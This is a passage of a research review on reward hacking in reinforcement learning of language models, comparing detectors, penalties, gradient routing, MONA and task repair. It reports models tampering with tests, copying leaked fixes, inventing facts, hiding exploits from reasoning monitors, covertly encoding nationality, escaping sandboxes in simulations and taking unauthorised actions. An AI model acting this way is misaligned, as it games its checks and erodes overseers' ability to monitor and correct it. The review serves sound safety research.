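Wong and colleagues recommend setting a detector to catch most exploits even if it raises many false alarms. A missed exploit can dominate the update for its group, whereas a legitimate solution that the filter screens out usually has others like it. A sensitive detector also flags many of the unsuccessful exploit attempts that filtering with perfect labels would leave in the data.

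A probe set to catch most exploits can also raise many false alarms. On test responses from the coding tasks, the probe caught 13% of exploits while flagging about 1% of non-exploits. At its most sensitive setting, it caught 88% of exploits but flagged 40% of non-exploits. In one training run at that setting, the policy produced no exploits, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at first and almost none by the end. Over the same run, the share of exploits it caught in a test set fell from 89% to 48%, so the lack of flags could have been mistaken for success.

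Wong and colleagues tried their recommendations on two other tasks. In the medical chat task, patients' questions ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. A response scored 1.0 if it agreed with a physician's answer and 0.5 if it agreed with a wrong suggestion. This partial credit taught the policy trained without a filter to agree with patients who were wrong, even though correct answers scored higher.

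The first probe they tried did nothing to prevent this. They then made the probe more sensitive, used screening and replaced some hard questions with easier ones. Compared with unfiltered training, exploits fell by 22.4 percentage points and performance by 1.2 points. With a more capable judging model, a more sensitive threshold and easier questions, exploits fell by 23.2 points with no loss in performance.

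The probe reduced performance surprisingly little, given that at its final setting it caught 75% of exploits in a test set but also flagged 48% of the other responses. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds that a response is an exploit by only about 1.6. If 20% of responses were exploits, about 72% of the flagged ones would be legitimate. Performance probably held up because most ordinary medical answers can stand in for one another, as good readings could in Anscombe's averages, but an unusual answer with no substitutes would not have that protection.

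The biography task rewarded short accounts of famous people for detail, accuracy and quality, but gave detail double weight. Policies trained without a filter learned to invent facts. An improved judging model reduced exploits by 86.2 points, while an improved probe reduced them by only about 9. Accuracy after training averaged 0.32 with the judging model, compared with 0.11 without a filter and 0.49 when detail had its normal weight. The judging model therefore stopped most of the invention but did not restore accuracy to the level reached with normal weighting, although the different weights may explain part of the gap.

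Overall, Wong and colleagues concluded that "no intervention method fully mitigated reward hacking without impacting performance". The medical chat result is consistent with this, because exploits fell without hurting performance but only to the level seen in training without the loophole. That level was above zero because the model sometimes agreed with wrong suggestions even before training.

### Penalties and cleaner data in an arithmetic game

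Penalties worked better on a task with exact labels and solvable problems. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle that involves combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The model returns a solution file and a test file, so it can earn the reward by altering either one. A separate check, never used as the training reward, shows whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

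Khalifa and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were exploits. During reinforcement learning, exploits grew to more than 96% of the model's responses. The researchers then tried several remedies.

Removing the exploits from the o4-mini solutions before the first stage worked best. Exploits stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. Penalties during reinforcement learning kept exploits below 20% while true performance continued to improve. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also reduced exploits, but the stricter version drove true performance to zero and the milder one left it near 40%.

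Training on cleaned data succeeded here but failed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, where the data was generated differently. o4-mini produced its exploits without encouragement, usually when it couldn't find a solution. The other experiment began with a prompt that encouraged exploits, and that prompt influenced even the responses that didn't use one. So the way a team generates its data matters, as well as which responses it removes.

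Khalifa and colleagues used mild penalties. An exploit received 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1, and a failure received 0, so an exploit scored higher than a failure even under the harshest penalty. Ignoring a separate reward for formatting, one exploit in a group with seven failures would still get an advantage of 2.65. But in a group with four correct answers, two exploits and two failures, the harshest penalty gives each exploit an advantage of −0.70. Mild penalties can therefore work when the policy often finds honest solutions. They may have failed on the harder coding tasks of Wong and colleagues because the policy found honest solutions less often there.

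Khalifa and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where a team can run one exact check, and otherwise penalising any response that tampers with the files. That penalty is stricter than the one they tested, which did not apply to responses that solved the original puzzle. A simple comparison of the files would also flag a correct answer that came with an altered test.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports large gains from a graded penalty on coding problems. With Qwen3-14B, exploits made up 95.9% of the programs that passed the visible tests under ordinary training and 4.0% under the penalty. With the penalty, 37.6% of all attempts passed without an exploit. With Qwen3-8B, the share of attempts that used no exploit and also passed a hidden check rose from between 3% and 6% to 16% or 17%. On average, then, the penalty added many more legitimate solutions than it lost to false alarms.

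### Keeping flagged behaviour in a removable part

Gradient routing is an alternative to dropping or penalising flagged rollouts. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of parameters to a model, one to keep and one to remove after training. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, and flagged rollouts update only the removable one. The detector never changes the reward, so the policy gets no extra reward for avoiding a flag.

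One experiment compared a penalty with gradient routing on the Countdown-Code puzzles, using Qwen3-8B and a detector that recognised only one kind of exploit. With the penalty, the policy stopped using that exploit but used another in about 26% of rollouts. With gradient routing, exploits of every kind fell almost to zero after the extra parameters were removed, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Adding and removing the parameters without using the detector left exploits in about 22% of rollouts, so the routing itself made a large difference.

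In six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, policies trained with penalties or screening still used exploits that the detector missed. Gradient routing produced the fewest exploits, but the resulting policy often did worse on the intended task than one trained with penalties. Ward and colleagues suggest two reasons for the worse performance. The full model sometimes used exploits so consistently that it stopped producing honest solutions for training to reinforce, and some useful skills may have ended up in the parameters that were removed.

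They also used the method in supervised fine-tuning on records of coding agents' work. Half the records contained exploits, and the detector had labelled only a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the trained model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Both models solved about the same share of the tasks. Without such a prompt, most methods produced few exploits and the differences were unclear. Each result came from a single training run.

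Under gradient routing, the full model still earns a reward for a wrongly flagged discovery and can go on producing it throughout training, which gives the team more chances to notice it. But removing the extra parameters might then delete the discovery. A team could check for this by comparing the model's solutions before and after the removal. Ward and colleagues compared only the rates of exploits and correct solutions.

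### Filtering rollouts between two stages of training

A team can also stop reinforcement learning early, filter the policy's successes and fine-tune the policy on those that remain. Wang and colleagues did this with GRIFT, their detector based on gradient fingerprints. They compared it with random selection and with the effort test, which measures how early in its reasoning a policy can give the rewarded answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems each resulting model solved. Maths and coding solutions counted only if they passed the changed-hint test.

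| Training | Maths | Coding | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | not applicable |
| Loophole, no filter | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Policy before filtering | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on random successes | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Filtered with the effort test | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Filtered with GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

GRIFT did best of the three selection methods on every task, but its lead was sometimes small. In logic, it beat the effort test by about seven questions out of 230. In coding, fine-tuning on the successes selected by the other two methods made the policy worse, so fine-tuning on badly filtered successes can be worse than stopping.

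The gap between GRIFT and training without the loophole, 11 points in maths and 13 in coding, has several causes. Some exploits remained in the data (12% of the maths responses that GRIFT kept failed the changed-hint test), the filter may have discarded good solutions, and the two models were trained in different ways. Fine-tuning on only the responses that passed the changed-hint test would show how much of the gap a better detector could close.

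*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) filters the reward instead of the rollouts. It estimates what a trained model is being rewarded for, splits that estimate into features, and finds those that contribute unusually strongly to known exploits. Further training then ignores or penalises those features. Capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's, but a feature that contributes to exploits could also contribute to an unusual good answer.

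### Lost strategies and average scores

In all these experiments, the researchers already had a way to identify the exploits. They measured the harm from false rejections only through averages or not at all.

| Work | How researchers identified exploits | Where a lost strategy could show up |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Real tests, physicians' answers, accuracy and detail scores | Average test performance |
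| Khalifa and colleagues | Exact check of each answer | Share of puzzles solved |
| *HACKTRACE* | Judging model | Share of honest passes |
| Ward and colleagues | Known exploits, held-out tests, judging model | Share of tasks solved |
| Wang and colleagues | Changed hints, judging model | Share of problems solved |
| Beigi and colleagues | Examples of known exploits | Average capability |
| *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* | Judging model and manual checks | Not in the exploit rates it compares |

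The preliminary benchmark of December 2025 also relied on a known exploit and average performance. None of these measures would show that a filter had removed a new strategy. In Countdown-Code, the penalty could not remove such a strategy by mistake, because any answer that solved the puzzle, however unusual, was labeled acceptable.

Averages are also too coarse to reveal the loss of a rare strategy. Wong and colleagues' coding test had 238 problems, so losing a strategy that solved two of them would lower the score by only 0.8 points. Even the 4-point difference between training on their easy and hard tasks had about a 3% chance of arising from random variation. Comparing which problems each policy solved, and how, would be more likely to reveal such a loss.

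## Experiments on what is lost when unusual successes are held back

Ordinary training holds back rare behaviour even without a reward filter. The KL penalty discourages it, and clipping slows its growth. Training can also favour common solutions over rare ones that are just as good. Several research groups have measured the resulting loss by counting the problems a policy can solve at least once in many attempts. Their experiments are the closest evidence on what a policy might lose to a filter.

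### What a KL penalty charges for rarity

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to a behaviour y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability for it, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. The training objective is to maximise the sum, over all behaviours, of

π(y) × [r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Under the best policy, no small shift of probability from one behaviour to another can raise this sum. That requires r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every behaviour, and solving for π(y) gives

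π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model uses a strategy once in 10,000 attempts and everything else it does earns the same lower reward. The strategy outweighs all the alternatives together when exp(lead/β) is more than 9,999, so its lead in reward must be more than 9.21 × β. That is 0.92 if β is 0.1 and 0.092 if β is 0.01. With rewards of 0 and 1 the lead can't exceed 1, so at a β of 0.1 the best policy uses this strategy 69% of the time. It would use an equally good strategy that started at one in a million only 2% of the time. (GRPO sets its penalty against normalised advantages instead of raw rewards, so its values of β aren't directly comparable.)

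The penalty for moving away from the starting policy is the same for an exploit and a discovery that are equally rare. Farquhar and colleagues object that the distance it measures isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They add that developers can't easily choose the right penalty strength if they can't tell when exploits occur. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a policy learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

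### How clipping slows a rare choice

Clipping compares the policy during an update with the version that produced the rollouts. When a word fragment appears in a successful rollout, the objective stops pushing its probability up once that probability has grown by a set limit, usually 20%. One update can therefore raise a probability of 0.0001 only to about 0.00012, while a probability of 0.5 can reach 0.6. Even if the rare fragment's probability grew by the full 20% every time, it would take 47 updates to reach 0.5, and each would need a successful rollout containing that fragment. A single large step can still overshoot the limit.

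*DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28%, which would cut the 47 updates to 35, and kept the lower limit at 20%. The policy's responses were then more varied and its entropy stayed higher, meaning that it spread probability more evenly over possible next fragments. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 36% to 38%, a small change on a test of 30 problems. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that raising the upper limit also helped preserve entropy in much longer training.

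The lower limit has the opposite effect. It stops an update from lowering the probability of choices in failed rollouts too far. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed training with random rewards, where nothing useful can be learned, and showed that the upper limit still lowers entropy and the lower limit still raises it. The result depends on pretrained language models putting most of their probability on a few choices. In mathematics training with real rewards, adjusting the two limits prevented the policy from becoming nearly deterministic and increased the number of problems it could solve when given many attempts.

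### Rare proofs that training neglected

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied how GRPO affects rare solutions in a setting where exploits are hard to find. They trained a policy to write computer-checked proofs in Lean, using 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. GRPO greatly improved the policy's success rate when it was allowed up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but with several hundred attempts, the trained policy solved fewer theorems than the model it started from.

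Both can happen because a policy that solves a problem with probability p solves it at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds ten percentage points to success in one attempt and almost nothing to success in 512. Raising p from 1 in 512 to 1.2 in 512 barely changes success in one attempt but lifts success in 512 attempts from 63% to 70%. For a policy to solve more problems in many attempts, training has to make rare correct solutions more likely.

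GRPO mostly failed to make rare correct proofs more probable. For the first 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked the sampled proofs by their initial probability and checked which correct ones had become more probable by the end of training. Training often raised the probability of common correct proofs but almost never that of the rarest. GRPO's objective doesn't favour common solutions, so they suspect this is a side effect of the optimiser, the procedure that turns the objective into changes in the model's parameters.

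### Why a lone success can still be neglected

This need not conflict with the advantage of 3.87 that a lone success gets in a group of 16, because a rare solution is often not the only success in its group. If half the policy's attempts already succeed in a familiar way, an unusual correct solution gets an advantage of 1, the same as each familiar one.

Most groups also don't contain the rare solution at all. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. Let μ be the policy's overall success rate on a problem and τ the probability of one rare kind of correct solution. The chance that a group of N rollouts produces an update without containing that solution is

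(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that no rollout uses the rare solution. The other two subtract the groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, since these produce no update. If μ is 50% and τ is 1%, the result is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. The risk is highest at intermediate sizes, which many teams use to save computation, because small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

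Those updates can make the rare solution less likely even though it always earns the full reward. Suppose a policy gives one common correct answer a probability of 49%, one rare correct answer 1%, and each of fifty wrong answers 1%. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues use, every answer has its own adjustable score. The average update changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward, so the common answer's score rises 49 times as much as the rare one's. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare answer's probability falls even though its score rises. With a step size of 0.1, the common answer's probability grows by about 1.3% of its value, the rare correct answer's shrinks by 1.1%, and each wrong answer's shrinks by 1.2%.

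If the policy otherwise never solves a problem, groups without the rare success contain only failures and produce no update, so training on that problem never makes the success less likely. When the success does appear, it gets the full advantage of 3.87. But a strategy with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in only about one in 625 groups of 16, and a filter may remove it when it does.

Solutions the model never sampled can't explain the whole result in Lean, because He and colleagues tracked proofs that it had sampled during training. But the model trained on each theorem only once and then on thousands of others, and those later updates may have undone any gains for a rare proof.

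### Giving rare successes more weight

He and colleagues corrected the neglect with an "unlikeliness reward". It ranks the rollouts in a group by probability and reduces the rewards of correct ones by up to a quarter, with the most probable reduced most. Wrong proofs still get 0. If only the most and least probable rollouts in a group of 16 succeed, their rewards become 0.75 and 0.98, and their advantages become 2.2 and 3.0 instead of 2.65 each.

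The change can also push the policy away from correct work. If 15 of 16 rollouts succeed, the average reward is about 0.8, so a very common correct proof with a reward of about 0.75 gets a negative advantage. This slightly lowers accuracy in one or two attempts, which may be acceptable when the aim is variety.

The second remedy used each batch for two rounds of gradient steps. Once the common proofs reach the clipping limit, further steps act mainly on the rare ones, so clipping can help rare solutions catch up. The extra steps doubled the time spent on updates. The untrained model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and both remedies combined with a stronger KL penalty solved 8,065. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but didn't improve much on the starting model. On miniF2F, a standard test,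 the full recipe solved 50.6% of theorems in 128 attempts, no better than the 51.2% of an existing prover trained with GRPO.

Plyusov and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and multiplied every advantage in a group by (1 − success rate)^γ, where γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1, a group with one success in eight keeps 7/8 of its weight, and a group with seven successes keeps 1/8. This weakens updates that concentrate probability on familiar solutions, without needing to identify which solutions are unusual.

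*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) presents Cue-GRPO, which groups correct solutions by their form. It looks for 27 cues, such as a square root or the words "Case 1", and clusters solutions with similar cues. Under GRPO, a form that appears four times gets four times the total credit of a form that appears once. Cue-GRPO divides each solution's weight by its cluster size to the power 0.8. For clusters of four, two and one, the total credit changes from 4, 2 and 1 to about 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0. Further adjustments made the change milder in practice. Although Cue-GRPO is designed to help rare solutions, one of these adjustments cancels the extra weight for certain one-off clusters that look anomalous.

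The fourth study examined which kinds of reasoning training removes. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, then tested it on hard mathematics. After training, tentative ideas appeared 70% less often in its mathematics solutions, and backtracking appeared 80% less often. On the training puzzles, both fell by more than 95% while accuracy rose. This is a sensible adaptation when the first approach usually works, and even on hard mathematics the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 23% to 29%.

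They then added a novelty bonus for correct rollouts. They scored each rollout by how improbable its 100 least likely tokens were, on average, under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and compared that score with those of the other correct rollouts for the same puzzle. The bonus could range from 0.2 for the most unusual rollouts to -0.2 for the most ordinary. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, and success within 32 attempts reached 36%.

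| Work | Test | Attempts | Ordinary training | With more weight on rare or sparse successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Training theorems | 32 | 81.9% | 84.0% |
| Plyusov and colleagues | Mathematics tests | 256 | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | 90 AIME problems | 256 | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | 100 hard mathematics problems | 32 | 29.0% | 36.0% |

The gains are all in the same direction, but some of them are based on few problems. In the puzzle study, 16 problems were solved only with the bonus and nine only without it. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 23% of the time. Restored backtracking also explains less than the authors suggest, since only three of the 24 successful solutions to those 16 problems contained the patterns they associate with recovering from a wrong approach. The bonus also lowered accuracy on one type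 of training puzzle to 46%, compared with 79.5% under ordinary training, when measured at the point in training with the best mathematics results. Two of the other three types improved.

Random clusters produced about 40% of Cue-GRPO's improvement over ordinary GRPO on one summary measure, so recognising rare strategies doesn't explain all of the method's benefit. Lucky guesses may also contribute. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The Cue-GRPO policy alone solved eight problems, answering them correctly in 12 of 2,048 attempts. A policy that guesses more widely would also do better on this measure. The Lean results don't have this weakness, because Lean problems require a proof rather than only a final answer.

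### When the correctness check is faulty

Miao and colleagues' anomaly detector flags responses far from those the model gave before reinforcement learning, while Maniparambil and colleagues' novelty bonus rewards correct responses to which the earlier model would have given low probability. A team that used both could raise and lower the reward of the same rollout because it was unlike the earlier model's responses.

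The bonuses are only as safe as the check that decides which rollouts are correct. Suppose that one of the two successes in the group of 16 is an ordinary program and the other, the least probable rollout in the group, has replaced its tests. Ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of 2.65. The unlikeliness reward gives the exploit 3.0 and the ordinary program 2.2, so the exploit spreads faster while it is still rare enough to stop. Reducing the weight of groups with many successes carries some of the same risk, because a new exploit often first appears as the only success on a hard task. The case for these methods is therefore much stronger for formal proofs than for programs whose tests the policy can edit.

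### MONA and strategies that overseers don't understand

Farquhar and colleagues propose the opposite course for tasks where nobody can check the result reliably. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is aimed at exploits that need several steps, where an early action sets up a reward that arrives later. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

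reward for this step + expected reward for all later steps

MONA replaces the second part:

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer bases its approval on how useful it expects the action to be later, without seeing what follows. So an action that secretly prepares an exploit gains nothing if the exploit later succeeds. The overseer doesn't need to detect the exploit, as long as it sees no merit in the preparation.

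In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judging model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. For example, if the task is to recognise triangles with two equal sides, the model can write ten correct tests that all use such triangles, and then a program that always answers "True". Suppose varied tests and one-sided tests both earn 0.1, but the later program earns 0.6 with varied tests and 1.0 with one-sided tests. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the one-sided tests by 1.1 to 0.7. MONA scores the test-writing step at 0.1 in both cases.

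Farquhar and colleagues trained ten runs with each method, using the same rewards, and measured program quality with separate tests not used in training. The policies from ordinary training learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so they earned more measured reward than the MONA policies but did worse on the separate tests. Policies from both methods tried the exploit during training, so MONA's advantage didn't come from failing to find it. The setup was partly artificial because the prompt told the model to behave as a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve.

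A second experiment shows why the overseer must not base approval on results. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality. Ordinary training produced summaries that covertly signalled nationality through their tone, while training with MONA did not. But the hidden signals returned when the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the score of its decision. The overseer therefore can't approve an action it doesn't understand because the results are good, since exploits could gain approval in the same way.

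That restriction also rules out some discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues state that agents trained this way "will also not learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good", and they think Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. The loss is limited to strategies that the overseer undervalues. If approval always matched the best achievable future reward, MONA would find the best policy. An agent may also explain its action before the overseer judges it. A surprising one-step solution can still earn its full reward, as can a one-step exploit such as a program that stores the expected answers.

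The MONA experiments measured how well it prevents exploits, but not how much is lost when it blocks good strategies. The researchers designed all three test settings so that the strategy ordinary training learned and MONA blocked was an exploit. Measuring that loss would require a task that also has a sound strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm, and that developers could usually detect an exploit and change the reward before it did serious damage. They advised increasing monitoring first, and using MONA only where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable or where overseers could no longer rely on noticing them. That advice depends on how capable the systems are and how well people can check them, so developers can't assume it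 applies to later models.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later replaced the ideal overseer with simple classifiers trained to supply the approval. It used the third of the original settings, a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, ordinary training led to the exploit in 91.5% of episodes, and MONA with ideal approval led to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. In the best reported run with learned approval, the agent never used the exploit, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of episodes. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to exploit anything, so the absence of exploits may reflect weak training more than good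 oversight.

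## What AI training runs and physics detectors do with unusual results

Developers of large models encounter exploits in training runs that cost millions of dollars. In published accounts, they have described several responses besides screening and penalties. The most common is to repair the task that made the exploit possible. Particle physicists and astronomers also rely on automatic filters, and have developed ways to measure what those filters lose.

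### Repairing the task

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the electronics company Xiaomi trained two language models on coding, office, design and security tasks. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 in total. In many of the coding tasks, an agent receives an old version of a software project and has to fix a known bug. Some agents looked up the published fix instead. One agent, asked to repair the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the corrected code. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which presents Microsoft's software for training agents, He, Zhang and colleagues report that agents also found reference solutions in projects' version histories.

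A copied fix can be correct, so it would pass a held-out test. Only the record of the agent's actions shows where the fix came from.

Xiaomi removed later changes from the version histories, deleted files that could reveal the solution and blocked access to the network. A "hack agent" then searched the tasks for remaining leaks. It found many that had never appeared in training, and Xiaomi repeated the cleaning until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any task.

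Repairing a task separates exploits from discoveries without anyone having to classify a rollout. Once an agent can't access the published fix, it can't pass by copying it, but a strange patch that fixes the bug still passes. Repairs can also block legitimate work. An agent without network access can't download a package it needs, so Xiaomi kept the outside packages required to rebuild each project.

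Xiaomi also looked for tests that reject good solutions. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent read the instructions, the tests and the record of every attempt. The auditor worked out what a correct solution needed and compared its verdict on each attempt with the reward. When the two disagreed, the tests might be too loose if the solution had passed, or too strict if it had failed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, likewise describes a judge that examines passing code and a search for hidden tests that require assumptions the task does not support.

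One of Xiaomi's repairs changed the grading of security tasks in which an agent writes an input that triggers a particular bug. An existing benchmark accepts the input if it crashes the original program but not the patched one. When the patch is incomplete, a correct input crashes both programs and fails the test. Xiaomi instead checks whether the type and location of the crash match the original bug report. The instructions state the type and location, so the agent knows which crash will count.

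### Zero reward for confirmed exploits

Some exploits still work after the repairs. On most of Xiaomi's coding tasks, a grading model examines a group's rollouts together and can run extra tests. If the evidence confirms that a rollout relied on a leaked or outside answer, its reward is set to 0 before the group's advantages are calculated, so it gets the same advantage as a failed rollout.

The share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout both runs, or fewer than about 500 rollouts in a step of 25,000. This share excludes any exploits the grader missed and any rollouts it flagged but then cleared.

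Because Xiaomi requires evidence of a leaked answer, a rollout doesn't lose its reward merely for being improbable or scoring well. The same grader also ranks successful solutions by quality, however, and an unconventional solution could do badly there. Its criteria include how small the change is and how well it follows the project's conventions. Each success gets a quality factor f between 0 and 1, and its advantage A becomes

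λ × f × A

where λ is chosen to keep the group's total positive advantage the same. Like Dr. GRPO, Xiaomi's method doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so four successes in a group of 16 start with 0.75 each. If three have a factor of 1 and an odd-looking one has 0.25, the advantages become 0.92 for the three and 0.23 for the odd one. Training still reinforces the odd solution, but only a quarter as strongly as the others.

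If the odd solution is the only success, λ is 1/f and cancels the low grade, so the solution keeps its full advantage of 0.94. (Xiaomi caps λ, so a very low grade could still reduce the advantage.) This makes sense for discoveries, because when a hard task has only one success, there is no other to reinforce. Similarly, Xiaomi penalizes long answers only when enough of the group succeeds, which it says is meant to leave room for exploration on difficult tasks.

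Grading accounted for 12.7% of the $2.6 million spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model, or about $330,000. That money paid for judging quality as well as finding exploits. Anscombe's premium would have to include the part spent on the filter.

### A penalty that made exploits harder to see

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that accidentally penalised signs of shortcuts in the policy's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Features of solutions associated with exploits became 26% more common, while words associated with exploits became 61% less common. The share of exploits that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the scoring could not see the reasoning, mentions of exploits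 stayed roughly constant.

If exploits increased by 26%, as the features associated with them did, the number of unmentioned exploits roughly quadrupled. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A detector that reads the reasoning is still useful, but it stays useful longer if its flags do not lower the reward.

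Anthropic has a similar policy. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that the company does not train its models directly against the monitors that watch reinforcement learning. When a monitor detects an exploit, engineers look for the cause, such as a wrong reward or a weakness in the task, and fix it. The company does use the monitors to screen example responses before supervised fine-tuning.

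Anthropic also uses penalties, but in separate tasks. It built these tasks after early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes gained access they shouldn't have or took destructive shortcuts. The tasks tempt the policy to do the same and penalise it if it does. They give no reward for finishing the work, so the policy can't earn more by taking the same shortcut covertly. Because the penalties apply only in these tasks, a discovery in an ordinary task keeps its reward.

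### Rolling back, freezing and pausing

By the time a team notices an exploit, many updates may already have reinforced it. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February 2026 for this reason, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that never mentioned a reviewer, and had learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model learned these behaviors, changed the tasks and resumed training.

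The rollback removed the bad habits completely, which zeroing the reward of later rollouts might not have done. It also removed everything legitimate the policy had learned in those three days. Common skills would probably return, because the policy would practise them again, but a strategy it had found by luck might not. At the Beam run's rate of more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, three days would produce nearly 11 million. A team that saves such rollouts can search them for good solutions even after discarding the model trained on them.

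In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems ranging from exploits to broken instructions, and returned them to training only after repairing them. Wrongly flagging a task does less lasting damage than wrongly penalizing a rollout, because the task goes back into training.

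Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty tasks in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This is reasonable, but the criteria could become too strict, because wrongly upheld flags are seldom discovered.

Accepting too many exploits can cause harm well beyond the original task. Anthropic measured this by training a model on 80 real tasks known to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted computer environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several released models. This is an extreme case because the training concentrated on exploitable tasks, but the result supports treating false acceptance as a serious error when exploits are widespread.

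OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped for two weeks and Anthropic for several. OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and an automatic pause follows if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. A pause gives people time to run a check before the next update.

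| Response | If the flag is right | If the flagged rollout was a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Zero its reward | Treats the exploit as a failure | Treats the discovery as a failure |
| Drop it | The exploit gains nothing from this rollout | The discovery gains nothing from this rollout |
| Penalise it | Pushes the policy away from the exploit, or towards hiding it | Pushes the policy away from the discovery |
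| Repair the task | The exploit stops working | The discovery still works, if the repaired task allows it |
| Roll back | Removes what the policy learned from the exploit | Removes the discovery and other recent learning |
| Pause | Stops the exploit from spreading | Delays the discovery |

Repairing the task is the best of these options when engineers can find the flaw in time, because the exploit then fails without anyone having to judge each rollout. Repair doesn't help when nobody can explain a surprising success, because there is no known flaw to fix.

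Neither Xiaomi's account of its defences nor Anthropic's accounts of its training monitor give the number of flagged rollouts that later proved legitimate. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the filters rarely reject legitimate work or whether such rejections go unnoticed.

### What a particle detector throws away

Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside CMS, one of the main detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. At about a megabyte per crossing, saving everything would mean storing some 40 terabytes a second, so physicists have to permanently discard the data from well over 99.9% of crossings. An automatic system called the trigger decides what to keep. Its first stage uses custom electronics, takes a few microseconds and passes on about 100,000 crossings a second. Software then reduces these to a few thousand.

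Physicists know that the trigger rejects some collisions they want, so they measure how many. "Zero-bias" triggers record beam crossings at random. Other triggers apply a looser rule than the main trigger but keep only a fixed fraction of the events that pass it. Suppose a loose trigger saves 1,000 events of a kind that physicists want, and 900 of them also pass the main trigger. The main trigger then catches about 90% of such events, at least among those that pass the looser rule.

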